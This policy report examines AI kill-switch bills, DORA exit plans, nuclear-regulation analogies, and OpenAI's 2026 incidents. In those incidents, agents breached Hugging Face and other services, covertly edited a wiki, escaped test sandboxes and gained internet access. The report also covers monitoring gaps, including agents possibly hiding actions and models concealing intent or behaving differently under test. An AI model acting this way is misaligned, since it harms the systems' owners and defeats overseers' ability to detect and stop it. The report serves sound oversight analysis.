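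The bill improves on the Fable 5 order by defining the grounds for a shutdown, requiring the secretary to explain the decision to Congress and setting deadlines for an appeal. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider milder measures than a shutdown, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

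However, the duty is only to consider these things, and the bill does not require customers to have a backup. Under an order, the company would have to notify users "to the extent practicable". Gartner, a technology consultancy, warned businesses in its *First Take* note that automated systems tied directly to one supplier's model would stop working at once if the government took it offline. Gartner has an interest in the warning because it advises companies on this kind of problem, but the technical point is simple, and software did fail when Fable 5 disappeared.

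Rep. Ted Lieu said on 6 August that Congress had to pass the bill this year because AI agents were already breaking into other companies' systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In September the bill was still at a very early stage (TechRadar, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). It will lapse if it has not become law by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

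British politicians tried to add a similar power to a cyber security bill. Under a clause proposed by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an emergency. *Alex Sobel's amendment* calls these "last-resort powers". Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the aim as dealing with a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Closing a whole data centre would be a crude way to stop one AI system, since the same building may run services for hospitals or banks.

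The bill had reached the House of Lords by 17 June, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a comparable power in the Lords, which suggests that MPs had not adopted Sobel's clause. He argued that the government has no clear legal authority to order an AI model shut down in an emergency, according to El Balad's Arabic-language news report *لندن ترفض مقترحاً لمنح الدولة صلاحية إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي عند الطوارئ*.

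The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, as Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reported from the BBC. The headline of *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, says that Parliament rejected the switch, but the article explains that Parliament had yet to vote in mid-September. It also reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, understood the government's decision, because one country cannot operate such a switch without the companies and the infrastructure.

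The government's objection is strong against a plan to stop dangerous AI from being developed, but weaker against Clement-Jones's more modest aim of protecting British infrastructure. A minister could usefully disconnect a faulty system that runs part of a British network, even if copies stayed online in other countries. But the power would not help against a system attacking from foreign servers.

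In Ansari's survey of ways to govern running models, 15 of the 20 methods already have a commercial technical basis, assuming the company running the model cooperates. None was adequate against a well-resourced state that did not want to comply.

Britain also has to worry about other countries shutting off AI systems it uses. The American order in June ended British access to Fable 5 as well. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reported the view that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology, a reliance that a domestic shutdown power would not reduce.

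### Exit plans

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit plan for any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and data to another supplier or back in-house. It must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. These rules are not specific to AI, but they can cover an AI model that a bank buys as an online service.

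DORA also puts the suppliers that matter most to the financial system under direct oversight. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities choose these suppliers, and one authority leads the oversight of each. The lead authority can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 1% of average daily turnover, for up to six months, on a supplier that does not cooperate with its requests or inspections. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it, so this oversight reaches their models mainly through the cloud companies that sell access to them.

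If a supplier leaves a serious risk unaddressed, national supervisors can, as a last resort, require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. Supervisors must give firms enough time to carry out their exit plans. Neither the American bill nor the British proposals link exit plans to the power to stop firms using a service in this way.

A regulator has to weigh the danger of a system against the harm of removing it, and exit plans can reduce that harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a suspected flaw in a model would cause €10 billion of damage if it were real, and that shutting the model down would cost its users €2 billion because they have nothing to fall back on. A regulator who compares expected losses would shut the model down only if the chance that the flaw is real exceeded 20%, since 20% of €10 billion is €2 billion. If tested exit plans cut the cost of a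 shutdown to €100 million, the threshold would fall to 1%.

A plan would let the regulator act on early evidence, and the provider would know it. Without one, the provider can expect the regulator to hesitate, even if the law sets no limit on what it can order. ONR is in this position at Sellafield.

A plan for leaving a supplier may still fail in an emergency. DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service, but a supplier cannot do this if the government has ordered it to stop. A bank that loses a model in an afternoon also cannot rely on a plan that takes six months. It needs DORA's separate contingency measures, such as a second model that already works with its software or staff who can do the task by hand. If many banks lose the same model on the same day and plan to switch to the same substitute, the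 substitute may not have enough capacity for all of them. Supervisors could check for this by collecting the plans and counting how many name the same substitute.

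## OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents and what outsiders could check

Exit plans and kill switches apply to AI products already in use, but for much of 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether to stop work on models it had not yet released. Its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves, accessed outside computer systems without permission in June, July and September. OpenAI paused several kinds of work in response and restarted most of it within weeks. People outside the company could check only part of the basis for these decisions.

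### The incidents

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the cyber abilities of several models with reduced safeguards, and it attributed the breach mainly to a research model that it used only internally. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the models had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

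Weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on them. The company admitted this in its technical report of 26 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Another episode became public only because outsiders found it. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, reported roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. It promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour.

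On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and an employee began a review soon afterwards. But the automatic stop failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). OpenAI does not plan to resume training that model.

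Anthropic and Meta also reported that models had escaped from test environments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Two of the 19 involved an OpenAI model. The count is useful because it comes from outside the companies that built the models.

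### What stopped and what carried on

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe most of the pauses. Several involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. Others involved Astra, then OpenAI's next major model.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | Restart | OpenAI's stated condition |
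|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs of its most capable models that could execute code or use internet tools | Straight after the July breach | Task by task over the following weeks | Stronger isolation |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After the July breach | After two weeks | Tougher testing of research environments and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
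| Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | 7 August | In stages | Moving the work to a more secure environment |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October | Repairs, tests of whether agents could escape, and no live internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Before 18 November | Still held back on that date | Meeting OpenAI's own safety standards |

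These pauses applied to research, internal use and unreleased models, so no customers lost access to a model. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August under stricter controls. Pausing training is much easier than withdrawing a model, because nobody outside the company depends on a model still in development.

OpenAI said the security work had caused substantial expense and delay to its research. It also estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. According to the newsletter thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman told a journalist that training was slowing because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Misaligned models do not behave as their developers intended.

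### Who approved the restarts

OpenAI itself approved the restarts. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. But the August and September posts don't identify who approved any particular restart.

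In November OpenAI set out a fuller procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Under this procedure, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so the company seems free to decide when to involve the group. These reviews resemble ONR's hold points, except that OpenAI can proceed without anyone else's agreement.

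Astra shows how much depends on the company's own judgement. OpenAI wrote the definition of a "Critical" cyber capability, tested the model against it and announced on 1 September both that Astra had reached that level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The rating did have practical effects. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra was Critical, its framework required it to slow development. OpenAI also planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first.

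OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. The July breach came mainly from an internal model.

OpenAI also has rules for stopping a run. Since August, it has alerted its safety, security and research teams when monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. It expects them to pause the run unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September the pause took about two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central system that can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It addresses only the delay after the command, which someone still has to give.

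OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and will continue to do so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* pointed out that the company had not described those safeguards. Without a description, outsiders will have no way to judge whether the safeguards are good enough to restore access.

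### What METR and Redwood could see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate AI safety, to analyse the July incident. Their report was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had missed warnings weeks before that, so outside readers have to rely largely on its own account to judge whether it could have prevented the breach.

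The two groups had broader access in a separate pilot review from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see OpenAI's code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff. The researchers had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide some of their actions from monitoring. This is good evidence that outsiders with this much access can find problems the company has missed.

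OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the groups could not independently disclose what it had removed. The summary appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit, and described the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in its products, but the groups had not verified this.

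Some of the best outside evidence came from people with no special access. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in its own systems, and Nightingale's researchers used the wiki's edit history to reconstruct deleted pages. OpenAI could not have blocked either finding, but outsiders can make such discoveries only when agents leave traces that somebody keeps and examines.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by 23 October OpenAI had informed over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that came to light after the Hugging Face breach. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control",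 and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. These are one side's allegations, but the case could bring out internal documents that OpenAI would not otherwise publish.

### Assessors inside the company

In September Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. He was responding to a similar pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations.

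| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training |

Apollo has published the most about its terms. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and produce two public reports. The team will look for evidence on four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Any of these claims could prove false, which makes them more useful to test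 than a general assurance that the models are safe.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions, which is an improvement on the pilot review. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

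The restriction on contact with employees is the most contested. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Her group had exposed the wiki episode, so she has reason to distrust the company's disclosures, but her criticism is important because assessors learn about unexpected problems mostly from people who have already noticed them.

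OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The company had also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators after the July breach. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him calling Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back.

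OpenAI chose all four assessors and will provide the tools and computing power for Apollo's tests. Boise State Public Radio's report does not mention who pays the assessors. If OpenAI does, that would not necessarily compromise them, since ONR also recovers its costs from the operators it regulates. But Sellafield Ltd cannot choose its regulator, limit which buildings inspectors may see, or edit what ONR publishes.

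### The accord and the law

OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi says the programme plausibly meets the accord but falls short of Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. OpenAI's announcement mentions the accord but not the pledge.

Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can let outsiders in before anyone has settled what they should examine, and it can narrow their access later. The European Commission's powers under the AI Act, by contrast, do not depend on a provider's consent.

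In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI says it wants California to amend SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, to require developers to monitor their models for potential serious incidents during training and testing. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it also asks governments to strengthen public bodies that test models before release and to support independent assessments. OpenAI already does much of the monitoring, so the requirement would probably cost it less than it would cost competitors that do not. Neither proposal, as OpenAI describes it, would give a regulator the power to approve a training run.

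### Why the tests prove so little

The best available tests of an AI model's safety can produce reassuring results for the wrong reasons. Assessors would face this problem even with complete access, but Sellafield's inspectors do not have it.

Some tests have become too easy to show the limits of what a model can do. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit known software weaknesses. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a replacement from 20 more recent weaknesses. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the new version. In assessments led by experts, Astra also found previously unknown weaknesses in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

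Tests of behaviour have a different weakness. After the July breach, OpenAI gave models very difficult tasks and a tempting but forbidden target, to see whether they would attack it instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the target in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. The conditions were the same, so OpenAI has reason to call the difference progress.

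But how strong a score of zero is as evidence depends on how many tests were run. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 100. A model that attacks such targets 3% of the time would still pass all 100 about once in every 20 runs of the full set. In 10,000 similar tasks, the same model would attack about 300 times.

More tests would not help if the model behaves differently when a task looks like a test. Training against bad behaviour might teach a model to respect limits, or it might teach it to avoid situations that resemble traps. Çıtak (2025), in *OpenAI's anti-scheming AI training backfires*, reported that training meant to prevent hidden goals had made models better at passing tests while concealing their behaviour. This short news account covers earlier models, so it shows that the problem is possible but not that Astra has it.

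OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to learn, but a new kind of failure may have to happen at least once before a test exists for it.

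For this reason OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring models as they work, partly by reading their chain of thought, the text a model generates while working through a problem. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easy to catch. But in 2025 OpenAI found that this technique does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, has said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so the records are least reliable for the most capable models, which most need monitoring.

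In September, the monitoring caught the model within 15 minutes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that agents escaped from isolated environments and reached the live internet in security tests before the October restart. OpenAI found no route that the agents could "trivially exploit" without the monitors noticing, but the word "trivially" leaves open whether an agent could have done so with more effort.

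### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, while its most advanced training was still on hold, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation would ideally be a safety case, as in other industries where failures can kill. The company's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because more capable models develop new and complex behaviour. By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases into its own process.

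Before the incidents, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) had argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that safety cases could help both companies that regulate themselves and governments, but that more work was needed before they could substantially inform decisions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie safety cases to deploying a system in a given context. Applying them to training is harder because the model changes during the run. An argument that was sound at the start may not hold a month later, so staff would have to keep updating it.

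OpenAI would be writing the safety case for its own work, as Sellafield Ltd does. But ONR reads Sellafield's case, applies a legal standard to it and can refuse permission. OpenAI is drafting the framework for its safety cases itself, and under its November procedure it also decides whether the protections are sufficient for each model. No equivalent of ALARP defines when the company has done enough, and no outside body has to agree before training continues. The embedded assessors may be able to test some of the claims, but they cannot stop a run.

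OpenAI's strongest argument for common rules is that a company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. OpenAI says it stopped training in September without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic has also delayed the early stage of training new models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents.

Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed a set threshold. The first threshold's criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

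The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

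## Which nuclear lessons carry over to AI and which do not

OpenAI borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Many researchers had already looked to nuclear history for lessons about AI, but most studied weapons and arms control. Sellafield and Hanford illustrate the narrower problem of regulating a dangerous installation that already exists, has a known operator and cannot simply close.

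### What scholars make of the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain to discuss governing AI. It sorts them into four groups, on the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. The last group is fairly new and comes closest to the problem of legacy sites. Works in this group propose that developers show that certain risks stay below a limit fixed in advance, that a single outside body with a clear mandate audit developers, and that developers report any event on an agreed list. None of the lessons Hatz draws from this group concerns a facility that falls short of modern standards but has to stay in use.

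The best-known objections are to copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert material from civil nuclear sites to weapons. OpenAI's chief executive and the UN secretary-general had both suggested a similar agency for AI. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) replied that the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium, which inspectors can detect in tiny traces. AI is software with uses everywhere, and developers increasingly publish it for anyone to download. Afina and Lewis would rather copy the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged launches, audits, and assessments of a product's direct and indirect effects.

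Afina and Lewis's argument is strong against a system designed to catch secret activity. It matters much less for a regulator like ONR, which knows where the waste is and who is in charge of it. A regulator would know the same things about a model that runs only on its developer's computers. Afina and Lewis also warn that depending too much on AI in critical infrastructure could create a serious vulnerability, the kind of problem Sellafield's regulators have had to deal with.

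Belfield thinks the nuclear comparison suits the largest AI models quite well (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). Training them takes enormous data centres and chips that few companies supply. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield concedes that his proposals would make less sense if progress stopped depending on ever more computing power, or if developers could spread training across many small sites.

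Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the nuclear frame inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Their criticism is fair where good sectoral rules exist. For example, a bank that already has to test its exit plans under European law gains little from the lessons of Sellafield.

Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, finding that researchers often use nuclear history for purposes that do not require the two fields to be alike, such as borrowing concepts or learning what to avoid. On this view, a nuclear policy that would fail for AI is still worth studying if the reason it would fail is clear. She also reports other scholars' cautions that history does not show what would have happened otherwise and that nuclear technology is a single case.

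### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people do not know enough about a technology's harms to justify restricting it. Technology Liberation Front's *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) quotes him on this stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Later, people know more, but the technology has become part of the economy and daily life. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

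Sellafield is a clear example of the late stage but fits the early stage less well. Its builders could have foreseen that waste in a sealed silo might one day have to come out, and they could have included a way to remove it without knowing how it would behave. Similarly, a hospital that buys an AI system cannot know how the system will fail, but it can be fairly sure that it will have to stop using the system at some point, so it can plan how to do so before anyone has identified a harm.

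Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that researchers often cite the dilemma and neglect the remedies. One remedy is to consider what he called control cost, the cost of correcting a mistaken decision, and to prefer options with low fixed costs when that figure is unknown. Another is to keep alternatives available, so that no single technology becomes indispensable. He also listed signs that a technology will be hard to change: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

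By these signs, AI looks inflexible for developers but flexible for their customers. Belfield expected that by 2030 a single training run could need a five-gigawatt data centre and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. A customer that rents a model over the internet has spent very little by comparison, and can leave cheaply as long as it has an alternative and still knows how to do the work.

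Supply and demand affect each other, however. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which suppliers built capacity to meet expected demand, consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and demand rose to match. Similarly, a developer that has paid for data centres before it has the customers to fill them has a reason to encourage people to rely on its models.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with some forty years of experience and finds it less disabling than it sounds. Civil nuclear power, Collingridge's leading example, has killed far fewer people than its critics feared. The article attributes this to layers of redundant safety equipment, a small number of technically competent operators, and general agreement that the risks needed strict control. But it lists the disposal of high-level waste among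 the serious problems that remain, so its favorable conclusion about reactors does not extend to legacy sites like Sellafield.

The article puts AI in its most difficult category, technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many activities with different risks. Rules for "AI" as a whole can easily target the wrong activities. The article predates ChatGPT, and frontier AI companies are now few and technically competent, like nuclear operators. But there is still no agreement about the risks, and Hatz lists this among the main differences between the two fields.

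### Leverage, time, evidence and relationships

The nuclear cases suggest one finding on each of four points. Each applies to AI only under certain conditions.

| Point | Nuclear finding | What AI would need | Does this hold now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Threatening closure achieves little if the hazard remains; limiting new production may press harder | Developers that want to grow, and a regulator that can limit new use without ending existing use | The first part holds; few regulators have the power |
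| Time | Delay makes the job harder, and distant deadlines slip | Reliance that deepens the longer people use a system | Seldom for one model; probably for a task that people hand over to AI |
| Evidence | An operator can make an adequate case with incomplete knowledge if it can measure the danger and stop in time | Tests that predict how a system behaves in real use | Not reliably for models; largely for customers' reliance on them |
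| Relationship | Cooperation can speed up work if the regulator can still refuse | A regulator whose access does not depend on the developer's consent | In the EU for general-purpose models; not for approving training runs |

AI regulators may have more leverage than ONR. A fine on state-owned Sellafield Ltd takes money from a public clean-up, while a fine on a private developer costs its shareholders. Leading AI developers also want more customers, so a limit on growth would hurt them quickly. The limit on Sellafield's liquid waste relied on a similar motive, but ONR relaxed the cap when breakdowns delayed the work. The nuclear evidence for such limits is therefore weak, though the reasoning is sound.

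AI regulators mainly lack a power precise enough to limit growth in use without cutting off existing users. The American order against Claude Fable 5 targeted foreign nationals but ended access for everyone. The European Commission's power to restrict a model might include a freeze on new uses.

Private ownership also has a drawback, because an AI developer can go bankrupt or leave a country. Sellafield Ltd can do neither, and the British state will keep paying for the site however badly the work goes. If an AI company failed, its customers could lose the service, and there might be no money left to compensate the people it had harmed.

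Software changes much faster than nuclear facilities. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for about 15 months, while the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo is about 75 years old. Customers who lose a model can often switch to a rival, as some did when the US government turned against Claude.

An AI model is usually replaced by another AI model. A benefits office could change its model every year for ten years and end up with nobody who can assess a claim by hand. Its reliance on AI would have kept growing even though each model was easy to replace. The office may also have few suppliers to choose from, since the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) counted only a handful of companies that were truly competitive at the leading edge.

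No withdrawal so far has tested whether reliance deepens in this way. The best reason to expect it is 1983 research on automation, cited in *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), which showed that people who no longer do the routine part of a job are badly prepared to take over when the machine fails.

Short product lives make deadlines easier to enforce. Managers who promise to fix a model in six months will probably still be there when the deadline arrives, while those who set the 2059 milestone for the Magnox silo probably will not.

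Sellafield Ltd made up for its poor knowledge of its silos by monitoring them and stopping work if a reading was abnormal. Nuclear waste behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may behave differently when observed. A developer therefore cannot rely on test results as heavily as Sellafield Ltd relies on its instruments. A regulator that accepted an AI safety case with similar gaps in knowledge would be taking more on trust than a nuclear regulator does.

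Customers' reliance on an AI system is much easier to measure. Frimpong suggests asking whether staff could competently do the task today without the system. A manager can find out by switching it off for a day, without understanding the model.

Complete paperwork does not guarantee that anyone confronts safety problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's governance of nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'", so that serious safety problems persisted while the formal procedures looked complete. The paper would therefore require companies to document how they weighed one risk against another and why, as well as whether they followed the rules.

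ONR can work closely with Sellafield Ltd because everyone knows that ONR could refuse permission. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that the regulators it studied in medicines, food, finance, transport, energy and communications all have a basis in statute. None of these sectors treats voluntary standards as enough. The access that OpenAI has given to outside assessors resembles ONR's cooperation with Sellafield Ltd, but the assessors lack the power to refuse permission that makes such cooperation safe.

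The institute also compared the resources of ONR and Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. In 2022 ONR had about 671 full-time staff and cost roughly £90 million a year. By 2023 the British government had committed a one-off £100 million to the taskforce over 18 months, or about £67 million a year. These figures are old and the two bodies do different jobs, but the comparison gives some idea of what it costs to have enough experts to argue with operators on equal terms.

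Nuclear regulators have an advantage over AI regulators because their operators cannot move. ONR and Sellafield Ltd will have to deal with each other for the next century. An AI developer that dislikes a country's rules can stop offering its product there, and threatening to do so is most effective where people already rely on it. A small country could therefore have less leverage after many of its people start using the product.

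### What remains after switching off

A stop order works much better for AI than for nuclear waste, because stopping a model that runs only on its developer's computers can end most of the hazard. ONR's reluctance to order a stop makes sense at Sellafield, but an AI regulator that shared that reluctance would give up an advantage nuclear regulators don't have.

Some harm can still outlast an AI system. Frimpong calls this "AI debris" and distinguishes six kinds: lost public trust, responsibility that nobody accepts, lost skills, contaminated records, working routines that still assume the system is there, and unrepaired harm to people.

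In the best-documented example, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and youth services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. The government resigned in January 2021, more than a year after the authority stopped using the algorithm. According to reports that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

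Frimpong's other example is weaker. Between 2014 and 2017 Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. It had learned from ten years of mostly male hiring, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the project, but nobody has published evidence on whether the tool changed how its recruiters judged people afterwards. Frimpong acknowledges this and presents the case only as an illustration. There is good evidence that harm to individuals can outlast an AI system, but much less that its effects on an organisation's habits can.

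Switching off an AI system achieves almost nothing if its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, and no order can bring every copy back. Hatz notes that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. At Sellafield, for example, the regulator knows which building the dangerous waste is in.

Theft could have the same effect as publication. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, and that none could therefore be expected to stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee. Their security may have improved since then.

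A hospital that runs its own copy of a model with published weights does not lose the service when the developer goes bankrupt or a foreign government intervenes. Publishing the weights stops a regulator from recalling the model, but it also protects customers against sudden withdrawal, so rules that discourage publication would make some customers more dependent on their suppliers.

### Stop at once or build a fallback first?

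An example with invented figures shows when it is worth waiting to withdraw a flawed system. Suppose the system does 10 units of harm a month. Withdrawing it suddenly does 100 units of harm to the people who rely on it in the first month, and that harm halves each month afterward, for a total of 200 units.

The operator could instead keep the system running while it builds a fallback, then withdraw the system once the fallback works. For simplicity, assume that the fallback costs nothing and replaces the system completely. The only harm is then 10 units for each month of building. A six-month project would cause 60 units of harm, far less than the 200 from sudden withdrawal. At 20 months the two options are equally harmful, and beyond that sudden withdrawal is better. If the fallback already exists, the operator should stop the system at once, because each extra month adds 10 units of harm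 with no benefit.

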